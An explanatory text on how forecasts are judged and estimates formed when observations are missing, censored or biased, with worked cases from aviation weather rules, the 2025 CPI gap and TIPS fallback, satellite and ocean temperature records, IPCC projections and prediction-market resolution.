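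The FAA was right about the statistics. Conditions forecast as less likely than not should fail to occur more than half the time, as with the probability forecasts discussed earlier. But accurate warnings don't show that the dispatch rule is good. An airline could agree that the chance of trouble is one in three and still think the flight worthwhile if the aircraft has enough fuel to reach another airport. The percentages also don't measure the chance that a flight would have been unable to land, because the ceiling in a conditional line can be well above the minimums.

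A flight may be less likely to meet bad weather on arrival than one would expect from a TEMPO line. Suppose a forecaster thinks that spells of thick fog are 60% likely between two and six o'clock, and that they would fill a third of that time if they occurred. She would write a TEMPO line, but a flight due then would have only about a 20% chance of arriving in the fog. Under the FAA's reading, the airline still can't dispatch the flight.

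The FAA was open to better technology but wanted proof that it was reliable, and told the association to petition for a rule change.

### Exemption 3585

Airlines could already get a partial exemption from the rule. The FAA (2011) explained in a January letter that Exemption 3585 lets an airline dispatch a flight when a conditional phrase puts the weather below minimums but another part of the forecast puts it at or above them. The FAA first granted the exemption to People Express and transferred it to the Air Transport Association in 1988, before either interpretation. Other airlines under the same dispatch rules can apply to use it.

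The exemption limits how bad the conditional weather may be. Pardo (2010), in *Legal Interpretation of Application of Exemption 3585 to 14 C.F.R. §121.613*, an FAA memorandum, quotes the condition that the forecast visibility at the destination must be at least half the minimum for the expected landing procedure. The airline also needs two alternate airports, according to *Exemption 3585*, an article by AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots. The Newark flight would just meet the visibility condition, since a quarter of a mile is half the required half-mile. The airline could send the flight if it also met the other conditions, including those on alternates. This seems a better answer to the airlines' objection than ignoring the conditional phrases, because the flight can leave but has somewhere else to land if the warning comes true.

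The FAA reads the exemption narrowly. Pardo explained that it gives no relief from ceiling minimums. It also doesn't help captains with fewer than 100 hours in command of the aircraft type they are flying, whose minimums are 100 feet and half a mile higher than usual. In June 2011 the FAA (2011) told another airline that the destination and the alternates must all be in the United States. The January letter had also restricted the exemption to forecasts from the National Weather Service, but the FAA's *Request for a Legal Interpretation on the Use of Exemption 3585* (2015) withdrew that restriction as a mistake. Airlines can use the exemption with a commercial provider's forecasts if the FAA has approved their system for obtaining them.

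The FAA's 2007 letter also required both the ceiling and the visibility to be above minimums for a dispatch, but in 2009 the FAA decided that visibility alone was generally enough. Exceptions include the *circling approach*, in which the pilot descends towards the airport on instruments and then manoeuvres by sight to line up with a runway. Pardo's memorandum describes an airline that needed a ceiling of at least 1,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles for such an approach.

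Suppose the forecaster for the airport whose ceiling fell from 2,500 to 900 feet amends the forecast to a 900-foot ceiling and four miles' visibility for the rest of the afternoon. A flight that can make a straight-in instrument approach with a visibility minimum of half a mile may still leave, though it now needs an alternate. The airline can't dispatch a flight that would have to circle to land, because the ceiling is 100 feet too low, and Exemption 3585 wouldn't help.

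## What to do when observations are sparse, missing or late

The aviation rules in the last section assume that the airport's weather station is working. When an observation doesn't arrive, there are four main options, and airport forecasters use all but the third:

- keep the forecast and tell users that nobody is checking it
- replace the missing observation with indirect evidence
- use a fallback value, which is a number fixed by a rule written in advance
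- withdraw the forecast

### When an airport's weather station fails

When a station's reports aren't getting through, the National Weather Service tells forecasters to dial into the station first, since its instruments may still be working. If that fails, forecasters use the *total observation concept*, which means working out the conditions from nearby stations, radar, satellite pictures, weather balloons, aircraft reports, webcams and weather models. The service doesn't require a complete observation from the airport for a routine forecast. For relief flights after a natural disaster, it will even issue temporary forecasts for places with no observations.

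Indirect evidence is better for some weather elements than for others. Radar can show a line of showers approaching the runway, but a satellite picture of cloud tops gives little information about the height of the cloud base, which a pilot needs to know for landing.

The forecaster then adds AMD NOT SKED ("amendment not scheduled") to the forecast. The remark means she had enough evidence to write the forecast but won't amend it before the next routine issue, typically six hours later. Forecasts for airports with part-time observations carry the same remark. One of the service's example forecasts runs from 02:00 to midnight UTC, with no amendments scheduled between 05:00 and 18:00.

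Pilots need the remark because the absence of an amendment is normally evidence that the forecast is still right. Suppose 10 in every 100 forecasts go wrong before the next routine issue, and a forecaster with a working station amends eight of them. Of the 92 forecasts she leaves alone, two are wrong, or about 2%. Without the station she leaves all 100 alone and 10% are wrong, though the wording of the forecast could be identical in both cases.

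A forecaster can also limit the warning to certain elements. At some automated stations, a human observer adds what the instruments can't report, but only for part of the day. For the remaining hours, the forecaster can write AMD LTD TO CLD VIS AND WIND, which means she will amend the forecast only for changes in cloud, visibility or wind. If she can't tell whether fog or snow is reducing the visibility, and the difference is crucial, she should suspend amendments altogether. She may also suspend them, as she would for a failed station, if she strongly suspects that the station's data are unrepresentative.

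A forecaster withdraws a forecast by issuing one marked NIL, which has no content. The service allows this only as a last resort, generally when observations have been missing for more than six hours and the other evidence can't support a forecast. She must then explain in writing what was missing, what she tried and why she gave up, whereas AMD NOT SKED needs no paperwork. The service restricts NIL forecasts because they disrupt airlines and send users elsewhere for weather information. That is a good reason as long as the forecaster can still do better than users could by themselves. If she can't, an official forecast may give them more confidence than the evidence justifies.

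### A price index that nobody collected

The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the US consumer price index (CPI), which measures the prices households pay, from monthly surveys of shops and rented homes. A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 stopped the October survey. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025) reported that the bureau had cancelled the October release and moved the November figures to 18 December. That was after the Federal Reserve's last meeting of the year, so the central bank had to set interest rates in December without an official index for either October or November.

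The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not ask shops and tenants about October afterwards. It judged that doing so would be costly and possibly inaccurate, because its surveys don't rely on people's memories (*2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*).

The Treasury needed a number sooner. It sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), bonds whose principal rises and falls with the CPI, and October's index helps set their value for each day in December and January. The terms of the bonds provide for this case. If the bureau hasn't reported an index by the last day of the following month, the Treasury calculates one by assuming that prices rose at the average monthly rate of the last twelve months for which it has data:

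October 2025 = September 2025 × (September 2025 ÷ September 2024)^(1/12).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) had put the September 2025 index at 324.800, and a year earlier it was 315.301. The calculation is therefore:

324.800 ÷ 315.301 = 1.030127

1.030127^(1/12) = 1.002477

324.800 × 1.002477 = 325.604.

The twelfth root turns a yearly rise of 3.01% into the equivalent compound monthly rise, 0.248%. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025) announced the figure of 325.604 on 26 November. The Treasury calculated this forecast from earlier prices alone, but said it would keep using the figure for its payments even if the bureau later reported an actual index for October.

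The regulation, as quoted by TipsWatch, a website about inflation-linked investments, makes one exception to this rule. If an actual index arrives late, the Treasury will use it in the formula for any later month that is also missing, but won't revise payments based on the earlier fallback value. For example, if the bureau had published the October index late and then missed November, payments that depended on October would still have used 325.604, but the Treasury would have calculated November's fallback value from the actual October index.

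### Estimating October after November

The November index, published on 18 December, was 324.122, which was lower than September's. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland used the new figures to fill the gap. The Cleveland Fed's *Methodological Approach to Interpolating Missing October 2025 CPI Data* (2025) assumes that prices changed by the same percentage in October as in November. For the overall index, this gives a monthly change of

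√(324.122 ÷ 324.800) − 1 = −0.104%,

and an October index of 324.461. The Treasury's number is 1.143 points higher, or 0.35%. Sampling error is much too small to explain this, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2025) puts the standard error of a one-month change at 0.03%.

More than half of the gap is probably seasonal. TIPS use an index without seasonal adjustment, which tends to be weak in late autumn. It fell by 0.2% from September to November 2025, while the seasonally adjusted index rose by 0.2%. In 2024 the unadjusted index rose by only 0.06% over the same two months. The Treasury's rule spreads the year's inflation evenly over twelve months, so its estimates tend to be too high at this time of year. If November had also been missing, the rule would have given 326.410, about 0.7% above the index the bureau published.

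Some of the rest is explained by how the bureau handled the missing prices. Its software normally estimates a missing price from the price changes of similar items in the same month. In October no such changes were available, so as a last resort the software carried forward the last price collected. For most goods and services, new prices soon replaced these. But the bureau surveys each group of rented homes only twice a year, and it had last visited the October group in April. Copying April's rents into October left the rent index flat for a month, and the index stayed too low until the bureau visited those homes again in April 2026.

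Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics later recalculated the rent indexes with other methods, such as interpolation and the group's own past trend. These methods gave October indexes 0.24% to 0.59% higher for rent and for what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. The two make up about a third of the CPI, so the November total was probably 0.1% to 0.2% too low. Correcting it would raise the interpolated October index by half as much and close less than a third of the gap with the Treasury's number.

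In April 2026 all the methods gave nearly the same rent index, between 445.02 and 445.10, but the published index rose by 0.49% that month, compared with 0.23% under interpolation. About half of the published rise was left over from October, so reading it as one month's growth would wrongly suggest that rents were suddenly accelerating.

The missing data also made other people's forecasts look worse. According to CME Group, the consensus forecast for annual inflation in November was 3.1%, and the published figure was 2.7%. Part of that 0.4-point gap came from rents that the bureau had copied from April, so the gap is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems.

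### Why the payment and the estimate should differ

The interpolated index is probably closer to October's actual prices than the Treasury's number, because it uses the November survey. But this doesn't mean the Treasury should have based payments on it. The Treasury needed a number for December, and the November index didn't come out until December 18. Meanwhile, investors were buying and selling the bonds at prices that depended on the October index, and changing it later would have raised the question of who owed money to whom.

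The Treasury is also the debtor, so a lower index saves it money. If it could choose a method after seeing the November figures, investors would have reason to suspect its choice. Under the existing rule, anyone can check the result from the two September figures, as one TipsWatch reader did.

The error is also small and mostly temporary. On 1 January, when the October index alone determined the value of the bonds, an investor with $10,000 of principal had about $35 more than under the interpolated index. By 1 February, the November index had replaced it and the difference was gone. But if a bond matured on 15 January, its owner kept about $19 of the excess. TipsWatch points out that the error can also have a lasting effect on retirees whose required yearly withdrawals depend on the value of their savings on 31 December.

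The formula is not necessarily the best available. A rule that allowed for the usual autumn weakness would have come closer to the interpolated figure and been just as easy to check. It would be best to adopt such a rule before the next gap in observations, while nobody knows who would gain from it.

The requirements for an estimate depend on its purpose. The Cleveland Fed interpolated because it wanted to measure the trend in inflation, for which it needed the two-month change to be right. It even ignored the few October prices that the bureau had obtained. Petrol prices, for example, fell by 2.1% in October and rose by 3.0% in November after seasonal adjustment, whereas interpolation makes them rise by about 0.4% in each month.

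The same bank used a different method for its model that predicts inflation in the current month. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) fills in October with the model's own estimates from the day before the November release, then calculates November's change from them. Any error in the October estimate therefore produces an opposite error in November. With the Treasury's number for October, for example, prices would have risen by 0.25% in October and fallen by 0.46% in November, instead of falling by 0.10% in each month.

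The bureau handled October's missing data in four ways. It printed a dash in its tables, used carried-forward prices to calculate November, took the geometric mean of September and November for seasonal adjustment, and averaged the other eleven months for the annual figure. These treatments are consistent because a table of measurements should show that one is missing, but seasonal adjustment software needs a number for every month.

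Of these methods, carrying prices forward gave the least plausible estimate, since prices were generally rising. The bureau argued that the method was already documented and tested, and that a last-minute change could have looked like manipulation. The bureau had more time to deal with its survey of household spending, which also missed October and November. Perrins, an economist at the bureau, says it compared several approaches and consulted expert panels before deciding to adjust the survey's weights.

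Smaller gaps are routine. In August 2025, before the shutdown, the bureau was already filling in some missing prices with evidence from less similar sources, a method called different-cell imputation. Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reported that this method accounted for 36% of the prices the bureau filled in that month, up from 9% in February. The rise suggests that the bureau was finding close substitutes less often.

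### Learning from a few observations

An observation can also arrive on time and still be too thin to settle anything. Suppose a courier company forecasts that 10% of parcels on a new route will be late, and its record on similar routes makes this forecast worth about as much as 40 observed parcels. Two of the first five parcels are late. The company should neither keep its forecast of 10% nor switch to 40%. It can treat the forecast as 4 late parcels out of 40 and add the new ones:

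(4 + 2) ÷ (40 + 5) = 13.3%.

The five parcels get a weight of 5 ÷ 45, or 11%, so the estimate moves a ninth of the way from 10% to 40%. If the company later finds that 80 of the first 200 parcels were late, the weight rises to 200 ÷ 240, or 83%, and the estimate becomes 35%. This is the precision-weighted average from an earlier section, with the number of parcels used as the measure of precision.

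The calculation assumes that the parcels are independent and typical of the route, so five parcels from one van that broke down should count as little more than one. The company also has to set the forecast's weight of 40 parcels before it sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who dislikes the results could claim that the forecast was worth 400 parcels and keep the estimate at 10.4%.

Late data often differ from data that arrive on time. Suppose a company promises delivery within two days and checks its records on the second evening, when three of the five parcels have arrived. If it counts only completed deliveries, it will find none late. The two missing parcels are the late ones, so leaving them out until their records are complete hides the problem that evening. The same thing happens when a struggling shop is slow to return a sales survey, or when the worst-hit villages are the last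 to report flood damage.

A small sample with no failures sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. If an inspector tests 20 smoke alarms and all of them work, several per cent of alarms might still be faulty. Even if 14% were faulty, there would be a 5% chance of finding no faults among 20. If the inspector tests 200 alarms and all of them work, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.5% instead of 14%.

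### Readings that are only bounds

The company doesn't yet know how long the two missing parcels will take to arrive, only that they will take more than two days. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Instruments produce censored readings when the true value is beyond the end of their scale. For example, an automated airport station may report visibility only as less than a quarter of a mile. A forecaster who expects zero visibility should still forecast it, as with cloud above 12,000 feet.

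The usual mistake is to treat the limit as a measurement. Suppose the forecast is 42 °C with an error spread of 2 °C, and a thermometer whose scale ends at 40 °C is at the top of its scale. If we treat this as a reading of 40 °C with an error spread of 1 °C, the weighted average is

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 42 = 40.4 °C.

But the reading only means that the temperature is at least 40 °C, which the forecast already made likely. The correct calculation removes the part of the forecast's distribution below 40 °C and scales up the rest so that its total probability is 1. If the forecaster's errors are normal and the thermometer's own error is negligible, the mean of the remaining distribution is 42.6 °C. The reading should therefore raise the estimate slightly, whereas the mistaken calculation lowers it by 1.6 °C.

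If the forecast had been 38 °C, the same reading would have been much more informative, ruling out about 84% of the forecast's distribution and raising the estimate to 41.1 °C.

Censored readings also distort averages. Suppose the thermometer reads 36, 37, 38, 39 and 39 °C on five days and 40 °C, the top of its scale, on four others. Leaving out those four days gives an average of 37.8 °C. Counting them as 40 °C gives 38.8 °C, which is only a lower bound on the true average. The median is 39 °C however hot the four days were, so the median is a safer summary when fewer than half of the readings are at the limit.

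This thermometer can show that a forecast of 35 °C was at least five degrees too low, but it can't show whether 42 °C or 46 °C was the better forecast. Taking more readings that afternoon or averaging ten thermometers with the same scale wouldn't help. The forecasters need an instrument with a longer scale, or a neighbouring station that has one. The same problem arises when an AI system gets nearly everything right on a test, as a later section explains.

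## Climate projections against the measured record

A climate projection is a conditional forecast. It estimates how much the world will warm if emissions follow a given path and, usually, if no large volcano erupts. Most projections run for decades, so people have to rely on them long before the outcome is known, and the measurements made in the meantime are noisy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments, has to weigh projections against measurements in each report. In some disagreements the measurements turned out to be wrong, and in others the IPCC lowered the projections.

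### How much a short record can show

The global temperature rises and falls from year to year even when greenhouse gases don't, largely because the oceans absorb and release heat unevenly. During an El Niño, for example, the tropical Pacific warms the air for about a year. Kirtman, Power and colleagues (2013), in *Near-term Climate Change*, a chapter of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, put the standard deviation of these yearly fluctuations at about 0.1 °C. If the fluctuations were independent, a trend fitted to *n* years of data would have an error spread of

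0.1 × √(12 ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))) °C per year.

The error in a measured warming trend is 0.11 °C per decade for a ten-year record, 0.06 °C for fifteen years and 0.02 °C for thirty. Recent warming has been about 0.2 °C per decade, so a ten-year trend could easily be half or one and a half times the true rate. The real errors are larger, because some natural fluctuations last for years.

Averaging over a longer period reduces the effect of natural variability. Lee, Marotzke and colleagues, in *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021), found that this variability has a 5–95% range of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 °C for single years, but only about 0.15 °C for 20-year averages. The IPCC therefore states most of its projections as 20-year averages. But nobody can fully check a projection for 2016–2035 until 2036.

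Climate models produce El Niños, but not in the same years as the real ones. Averaging many runs smooths out these fluctuations, while the measured record keeps them, as a single run would. Even a perfect model's average would therefore differ from the record most of the time. RealClimate's *Issues and errors in a new Scafetta paper* (2022) criticised a test of climate models for using only the average of the runs and for treating the observations as exact.

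### Satellites that drifted

Since late 1978, weather satellites have measured microwaves emitted by the air, and researchers use these measurements to calculate the temperature of thick layers of the atmosphere. For years, the record compiled by John Christy and Roy Spencer at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) showed little warming in the lower atmosphere. Thermometers showed the surface warming, and models predicted that the air above would warm too. Christy and Spencer thought the models overestimated the warming.

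One error came from the satellites' gradual loss of altitude. The UAH team isolated the lowest layer of the atmosphere by comparing slanted views with nearly vertical ones, and a change in altitude affects the two differently. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed that this had produced a false cooling, and that removing it added about 0.12 °C per decade to the trend. Christy and Spencer then made further corrections for time of day and instrument calibration, which cancelled most of the increase.

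The satellites also drift sideways, so each one passes over a given place at a slowly changing time of day. Suppose a satellite first passes at three in the afternoon and ten years later at six, when the air is 0.2 °C cooler. Its record will contain a false cooling of 0.2 °C per decade, enough to hide all the warming at the recent rate.

The UAH team estimated this effect from the satellite's sideways views. When a satellite flies north, the air to its right is at a later local time than the air to its left, so the difference between the two sides indicates how the temperature changes with the hour. But a slight tilt of the satellite also makes the two sides differ, so the method gives meaningful results only if any constant error in the tilt is less than a tenth of the satellite's specified limit.

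In 2005 Carl Mears and Frank Wentz of Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), a research company in California, derived a time-of-day correction that had the opposite sign to Christy and Spencer's in the tropics. With the new correction, the measured warming of the lower tropical atmosphere was about the same as the warming at the surface. Christy and Spencer accepted that their correction had been wrong. Fixing it raised their global trend from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C per decade, which was still well below the RSS figure.

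Earlier versions of the RSS record used a climate model to correct for the drift in the satellites' measurement times, as Mears and Wentz (2017) explained in *Cross-Calibrating Satellite Microwave Sounders and the Influence of the Diurnal Cycle*. Testing climate models against such a record is circular, but only to a limited extent, because RSS took only the change in temperature over a day from the model, not the warming over decades. Still, if the model's afternoons cool too quickly, the correction will add a false warming. Mears and Wentz (2017) later published a version with an improved adjustment for the time of day in *A Satellite-Derived Lower-Tropospheric Atmospheric Temperature Dataset*.

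The remaining dispute is mainly about whether the tropical atmosphere warms faster than the surface, as models predict. Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against mainstream climate science, reported that the RSS record and one from the American agency NOAA showed this amplification, while UAH's did not. The agreement between RSS and NOAA is weaker evidence than it looks, since both used the same satellites and both took the daily cycle from a climate model. Weather balloons and surface thermometers are better checks because they have different faults. The 2005 correction removed much of the conflict over whether the lower atmosphere was warming, but it didn't show that the models had the right rate.

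### An ocean that seemed to cool

Lyman, Willis and Johnson (2006), in *Recent cooling of the upper ocean*, reported that the upper ocean lost 3.2 ± 1.1 × 10²² joules of heat between 2003 and 2005. They found that from 1993 to 2005 it warmed by an average of 0.33 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 5.3 × 10²¹ joules a year, so the apparent loss equalled about six years of average warming. They estimated the error from measuring the ocean at a limited number of places and concluded that it was unlikely to explain the cooling.

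A loss of that size would cool the top 750 metres of the ocean by only about 0.03 °C on average, so a very small instrument error could produce the same reading. The instruments were also changing. Researchers had long relied on expendable probes dropped from ships. A probe's depth is calculated from the time since it hit the water, so if it sinks more slowly than expected, its readings come from shallower, warmer water than the calculated depth suggests. From around 2003, as RealClimate noted, most of the data came from Argo, a new network of floats that move up and down in the ocean.

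The authors withdrew most of their finding a year later. *Correction to “Recent cooling of the upper ocean”* (2007) attributed the rapid cooling to two instrument biases, each substantially larger than the sampling error. Willis (2008) described them as a large cold bias in a small fraction of the Argo floats and a smaller but more widespread warm bias in the ships' probes.

A warm bias can produce a false cooling if the biased instruments become less common. Suppose the ocean's temperature stays constant, the probes read 0.05 °C too warm and the floats are exact. If the probes' share of the data falls from 80% to 20%, the average reading falls by 0.03 °C, which is about the size of the reported cooling. The actual floats that read too cold also lowered the average.

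The stated uncertainty accounted only for sparse sampling, so it didn't cover either bias. Tripling the number of instruments would have reduced that uncertainty and made the false result look more certain. Sea level was a better check because water contracts as it cools. Satellites showed the sea still rising, so the cooling could be real only if melting ice was adding enough water to outweigh the contraction.

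People look harder for errors in data that contradict their expectations, which can bias a record towards the models. The researchers addressed this concern well by identifying faults in particular instruments that others could check without using a climate model. The probes' warm bias also affected measurements that nobody had found surprising.

### The lower range in the Fifth Assessment

In its Fifth Assessment, the IPCC moved its projection towards the observations. The models gave a 5–95% range of 0.48 to 1.15 °C for warming from 1986–2005 to 2016–2035. Kirtman and colleagues instead judged a range of 0.3 to 0.7 °C "likely", based on several calculations that all gave lower figures than the raw models.

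| Basis of the estimate | Warming by 2016–2035 (°C above 1986–2005) |
|---|---|
| Models as they stood | 0.48–1.15 |
| Models aligned with the temperatures observed in 2006–2012 | 0.36–0.79 |
| The aligned range, lowered by 10% | 0.32–0.71 |
| The observed temperature of 2012 plus the models' trends | 0.29–0.69 |
| The IPCC's "likely" range | 0.3–0.7 |

The alignment stopped the models' excess warming up to 2012 from carrying over into the future. The further 10% allowed for evidence that some models responded too strongly to greenhouse gases. The chapter's trend calculation started from the 0.14 °C observed in 2012 and added 0.11 to 0.41 °C per decade. The middle of 2016–2035 is about 1.35 decades after 2012, so the lower limit is 0.14 + 1.35 × 0.11 = 0.29 °C.

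The chapter also attached a lower probability to its new range. The models' range covered 90% of their results, but the chapter described the new range only as "likely", which in IPCC language means a probability of at least 66%. That left up to a one-in-three chance of an outcome outside it.

The models had projected more warming than was measured, partly because warming had slowed from about 0.26 °C per decade in 1984–1998 to 0.04 °C in 1998–2012. With medium confidence, the assessment attributed the slowdown about equally to natural variability and to slower growth in the planet's net heating, which it attributed mainly to volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output. A natural cool spell usually reverses, so it is a poor reason to expect slower warming later. Kirtman and colleagues recognised that their projected trends might therefore be too low, but thought the evidence of oversensitive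 models roughly offset this.

*Near-term global surface temperature projections in IPCC AR5*, a Climate Lab Book post by Ed Hawkins, a contributor to the report, described the final range as expert judgement. A reader asked whether realigning the models with recent observations was moving the goalposts. It would be if someone used the realigned models to claim that the original projections had been accurate. But a new forecast should use the latest observations, as an amended airport forecast does. With the original alignment, the 2012 temperature was just below the models' 5–95% range. Hawkins noted that exactly where it fell relative to the range depended on the reference period, the emissions scenarios included and the treatment of places without observations.

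A decade later, Climate Lab Book's *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* (2023) reported that 2016–2022 had been in the middle to warmer half of the likely range and that 2023 was expected to be near its upper end. The Sixth Assessment had already raised the near-term projection by 0.1 to 0.2 °C in 2021, and Lee and colleagues remarked that this was as large as the "ad-hoc downward adjustment" in the Fifth Assessment.

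The Sixth Assessment's figures also allow a rough estimate for 2016–2035, the period used in the Fifth Assessment. The Sixth Assessment's central projection for 2021–2040 is about 0.7 °C above 1995–2014, which was 0.16 °C warmer than 1986–2005. Subtracting about 0.13 °C because 2016–2035 is five years earlier gives 0.73 °C above 1986–2005. That is slightly above the Fifth Assessment's likely range of 0.3–0.7 °C, and closer to the middle of the raw models' range (about 0.8 °C) than to the middle of the adjusted one (0.5 °C). The Fifth Assessment was right to doubt the highest model results, but it probably lowered the range too much.

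### Models that ran too hot

The problem recurred in the next generation of models, known as CMIP6. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022), 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous generation. *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) mentions two proposed causes, clouds that amplify warming more strongly and a different treatment of airborne particles.

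The very sensitive models tended to reproduce past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly. The Sixth Assessment put climate sensitivity at about 3 °C, with a 5–95% range of 2 to 5 °C. That leaves about a 5% chance that the true value is above 5 °C, but the share of models above 5 °C was more than three times as large.

Lee and colleagues therefore combined two estimates of future warming. One came from three studies that had adjusted CMIP6 projections to fit the warming observed so far. The other came from an *emulator*, a simple model of the Earth's heat balance, which they set to match the assessed sensitivity. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre. If this eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, each degree of warming must send an extra 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 watts back to space. While carbon dioxide is still rising, the oceans also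 take up heat, so warming at the moment of doubling is only about 1.8 °C. The total is then 4 ÷ 1.8 = 2.22 watts per degree, of which the oceans absorb 0.89.

The chapter gave the two estimates equal weight. The table shows the 5–95% ranges before and after, for the warming from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100.

| Emissions scenario | Raw models (°C) | Assessed range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 0.6–2.0 | 0.5–1.5 |
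| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 1.4–3.0 | 1.2–2.6 |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 2.2–4.7 | 2.0–3.7 |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 2.7–5.7 | 2.4–4.8 |

The upper limits fell much more than the lower ones. Unlike the Fifth Assessment's adjustment, this one followed a procedure that others can repeat, and it didn't depend on a short slowdown in warming.

It also rested on several kinds of evidence, including the physics of clouds and other processes, the warming since the 19th century and the climates of the distant past. A fault in old thermometers could distort the warming record, but it wouldn't change the chemistry of the ancient sediments used to study past climates. Suppose each of the three kinds of evidence made a sensitivity of 3 °C four times as plausible as one of 5 °C. If their errors were independent, together they would favour 3 °C by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If all three depended on the same thermometer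 record, they would favour it by only about 4 to 1.

The measured warming influenced both of the chapter's estimates, so they are not independent. Combining two equally wide ranges as if they were independent would have narrowed the result by about 30%. The IPCC instead averaged the corresponding percentiles, which leaves the width about the same. This was a sensible precaution against counting the same evidence twice.

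The assessed ranges covered few quantities besides global temperature and sea level, so researchers studying local rainfall or heatwaves still had to use the models directly. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues urged them not to weight every model equally in *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*. Hausfather and colleagues explained in Carbon Brief that keeping only the models that warm by 1.4 to 2.2 °C by the time CO2 has doubled roughly reproduces the IPCC's global projections, but discards 40% of the models, including some that may simulate local conditions well. For instance, drought risk in the American Southwest is largely unrelated to a model's sensitivity.

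They therefore also suggested comparing the models at the same amount of warming, whenever each one reaches it. A hot model might reach 2 °C in 2040 and a cooler one in 2055, but both can show what happens to rainfall in a world 2 °C warmer. The question of when that warming will arrive is handled separately, with less weight given to the hot models.

Not everyone accepted the advice. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) argued in a reply in the same journal, *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*, that the hot simulations are still valuable, and *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* made the same argument. Someone designing a flood barrier, for example, needs to know about outcomes with a 5% chance. Hausfather and colleagues agreed that the hot models are well suited to studying such risks, but objected to letting them raise the average.

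A model can match past warming and still be wrong. Kirtman and colleagues found that many earlier models reproduced the fast warming of certain regions only because they warmed too fast everywhere, and that these models got the geographical pattern of warming wrong. Selecting models by how well they matched regional trends would have favoured some of the worst ones.

### The record warmth since 2023

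The World Meteorological Organization put the average temperature of 2024 at about 1.55 °C above that of 1850–1900, the highest on record. The Sixth Assessment's central estimate for the 2021–2040 average is 1.5 °C. At a warming rate of about 0.25 °C per decade, that implies about 1.35 °C for 2024, so the year was about 0.2 °C warmer than the central projection. Natural variability alone can make a single year about 0.25 °C warmer or cooler than the underlying trend, and an El Niño had peaked around the end of 2023. The 2024 temperature was therefore high but within the projected range.

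This comparison tests the level of warming. Testing the sudden jump in 2023 would require comparing it with the largest jumps in individual model runs. How long the extra warmth lasts depends on its cause. Warmth from El Niño fades within a year or two, but warmth would persist if it came from a lasting loss of low cloud or from cleaner ship fuel, which emits less of the sulphur that brightens clouds. A run of years well above the projected trend would be much stronger evidence against the projections than one record year.

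The Fifth Assessment called it very unlikely that average warming for 2016–2035 would exceed 1.5 °C, while the Sixth gave the average for 2021–2040 about an even chance of reaching it. The later period and continued warming account for much of the difference. But the IPCC also used new data and methods that added 0.08 °C to its estimate of the warming between 1850–1900 and 1986–2005, so less further warming was needed to reach 1.5 °C.

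### What counts as an error in an IPCC report

The IPCC didn't issue a correction when its near-term range began to look low, and its own rules would not have allowed one. In 2010, during an outside review of its working methods, it drafted a procedure for handling errors (IPCC, 2010), which it adopted the next year. The protocol (IPCC, 2011) covers only errors of fact or accuracy that a report's authors could have avoided with the information available at the time. It excludes later findings, new interpretations and differences of opinion. An IPCC factsheet (2024) repeats these limits.

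Suppose an IPCC chapter gives a warming of 0.7 °C where the study it cites gives 0.4 °C. Anyone can report the discrepancy to the IPCC's secretariat. The current leaders of the relevant working group decide whether to pursue it, and if they do, they consult the chapter's lead authors. If the authors agree that it is an error, they usually draft the correction themselves, or with at least two outside experts if it needs knowledge they lack.

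If the authors deny the error, a small review group examines the claim within two months. If the disagreement continues, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. If that also fails, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", which describes the alleged error and leaves the matter to a later assessment.

Most corrections are much more routine. The IPCC's list for the Sixth Assessment's chapter on future climate includes changing "Meehl et al., 2014a" to "Meehl et al., 2014" and adding a missing row to a table. A more consequential slip is that one paragraph of the online chapter gives the assessed warming under the very high scenario as 2.6 to 4.7 °C, while the summary and the table give 2.4 to 4.8 °C. The protocol would cover that inconsistency, because the authors could have found it before publication. If the world warms by 5 °C under that scenario,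 the projection will have been too low, but that won't count as an error under the protocol.

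## Settling questions, contracts, accounts and damages after the event

If an IPCC chapter's authors keep denying an alleged error, the panel can leave the matter to its next assessment. A betting exchange that owes people money can't wait that long, and neither can an auditor or a judge. They need a rule that sets which figure counts, even if a better figure turns up later.

The rules differ mainly in how they treat late evidence. A prediction market may ignore it, accountants use some of it, and English courts use more.

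### How three platforms decide an outcome

A question's *resolution* is the official decision on how it came out. Metaculus is a website where people compete for forecasting scores. Kalshi is an American exchange for contracts on future events. Polymarket, whose traders bet on the Paris temperature, sells tokens. Winning tokens pay $1 each and losing ones pay nothing, according to Polymarket's *Resolution*.

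Kalshi ranks its sources in advance. Its contract on American football results, *FOOTBALLGAMEWIN*, puts the league first, followed by ESPN and six other news organisations and broadcasters. If the league and ESPN report different results, the league's counts. Revisions made after the contract expires don't count, so the payouts would stand even if the league overturned a result the following week.

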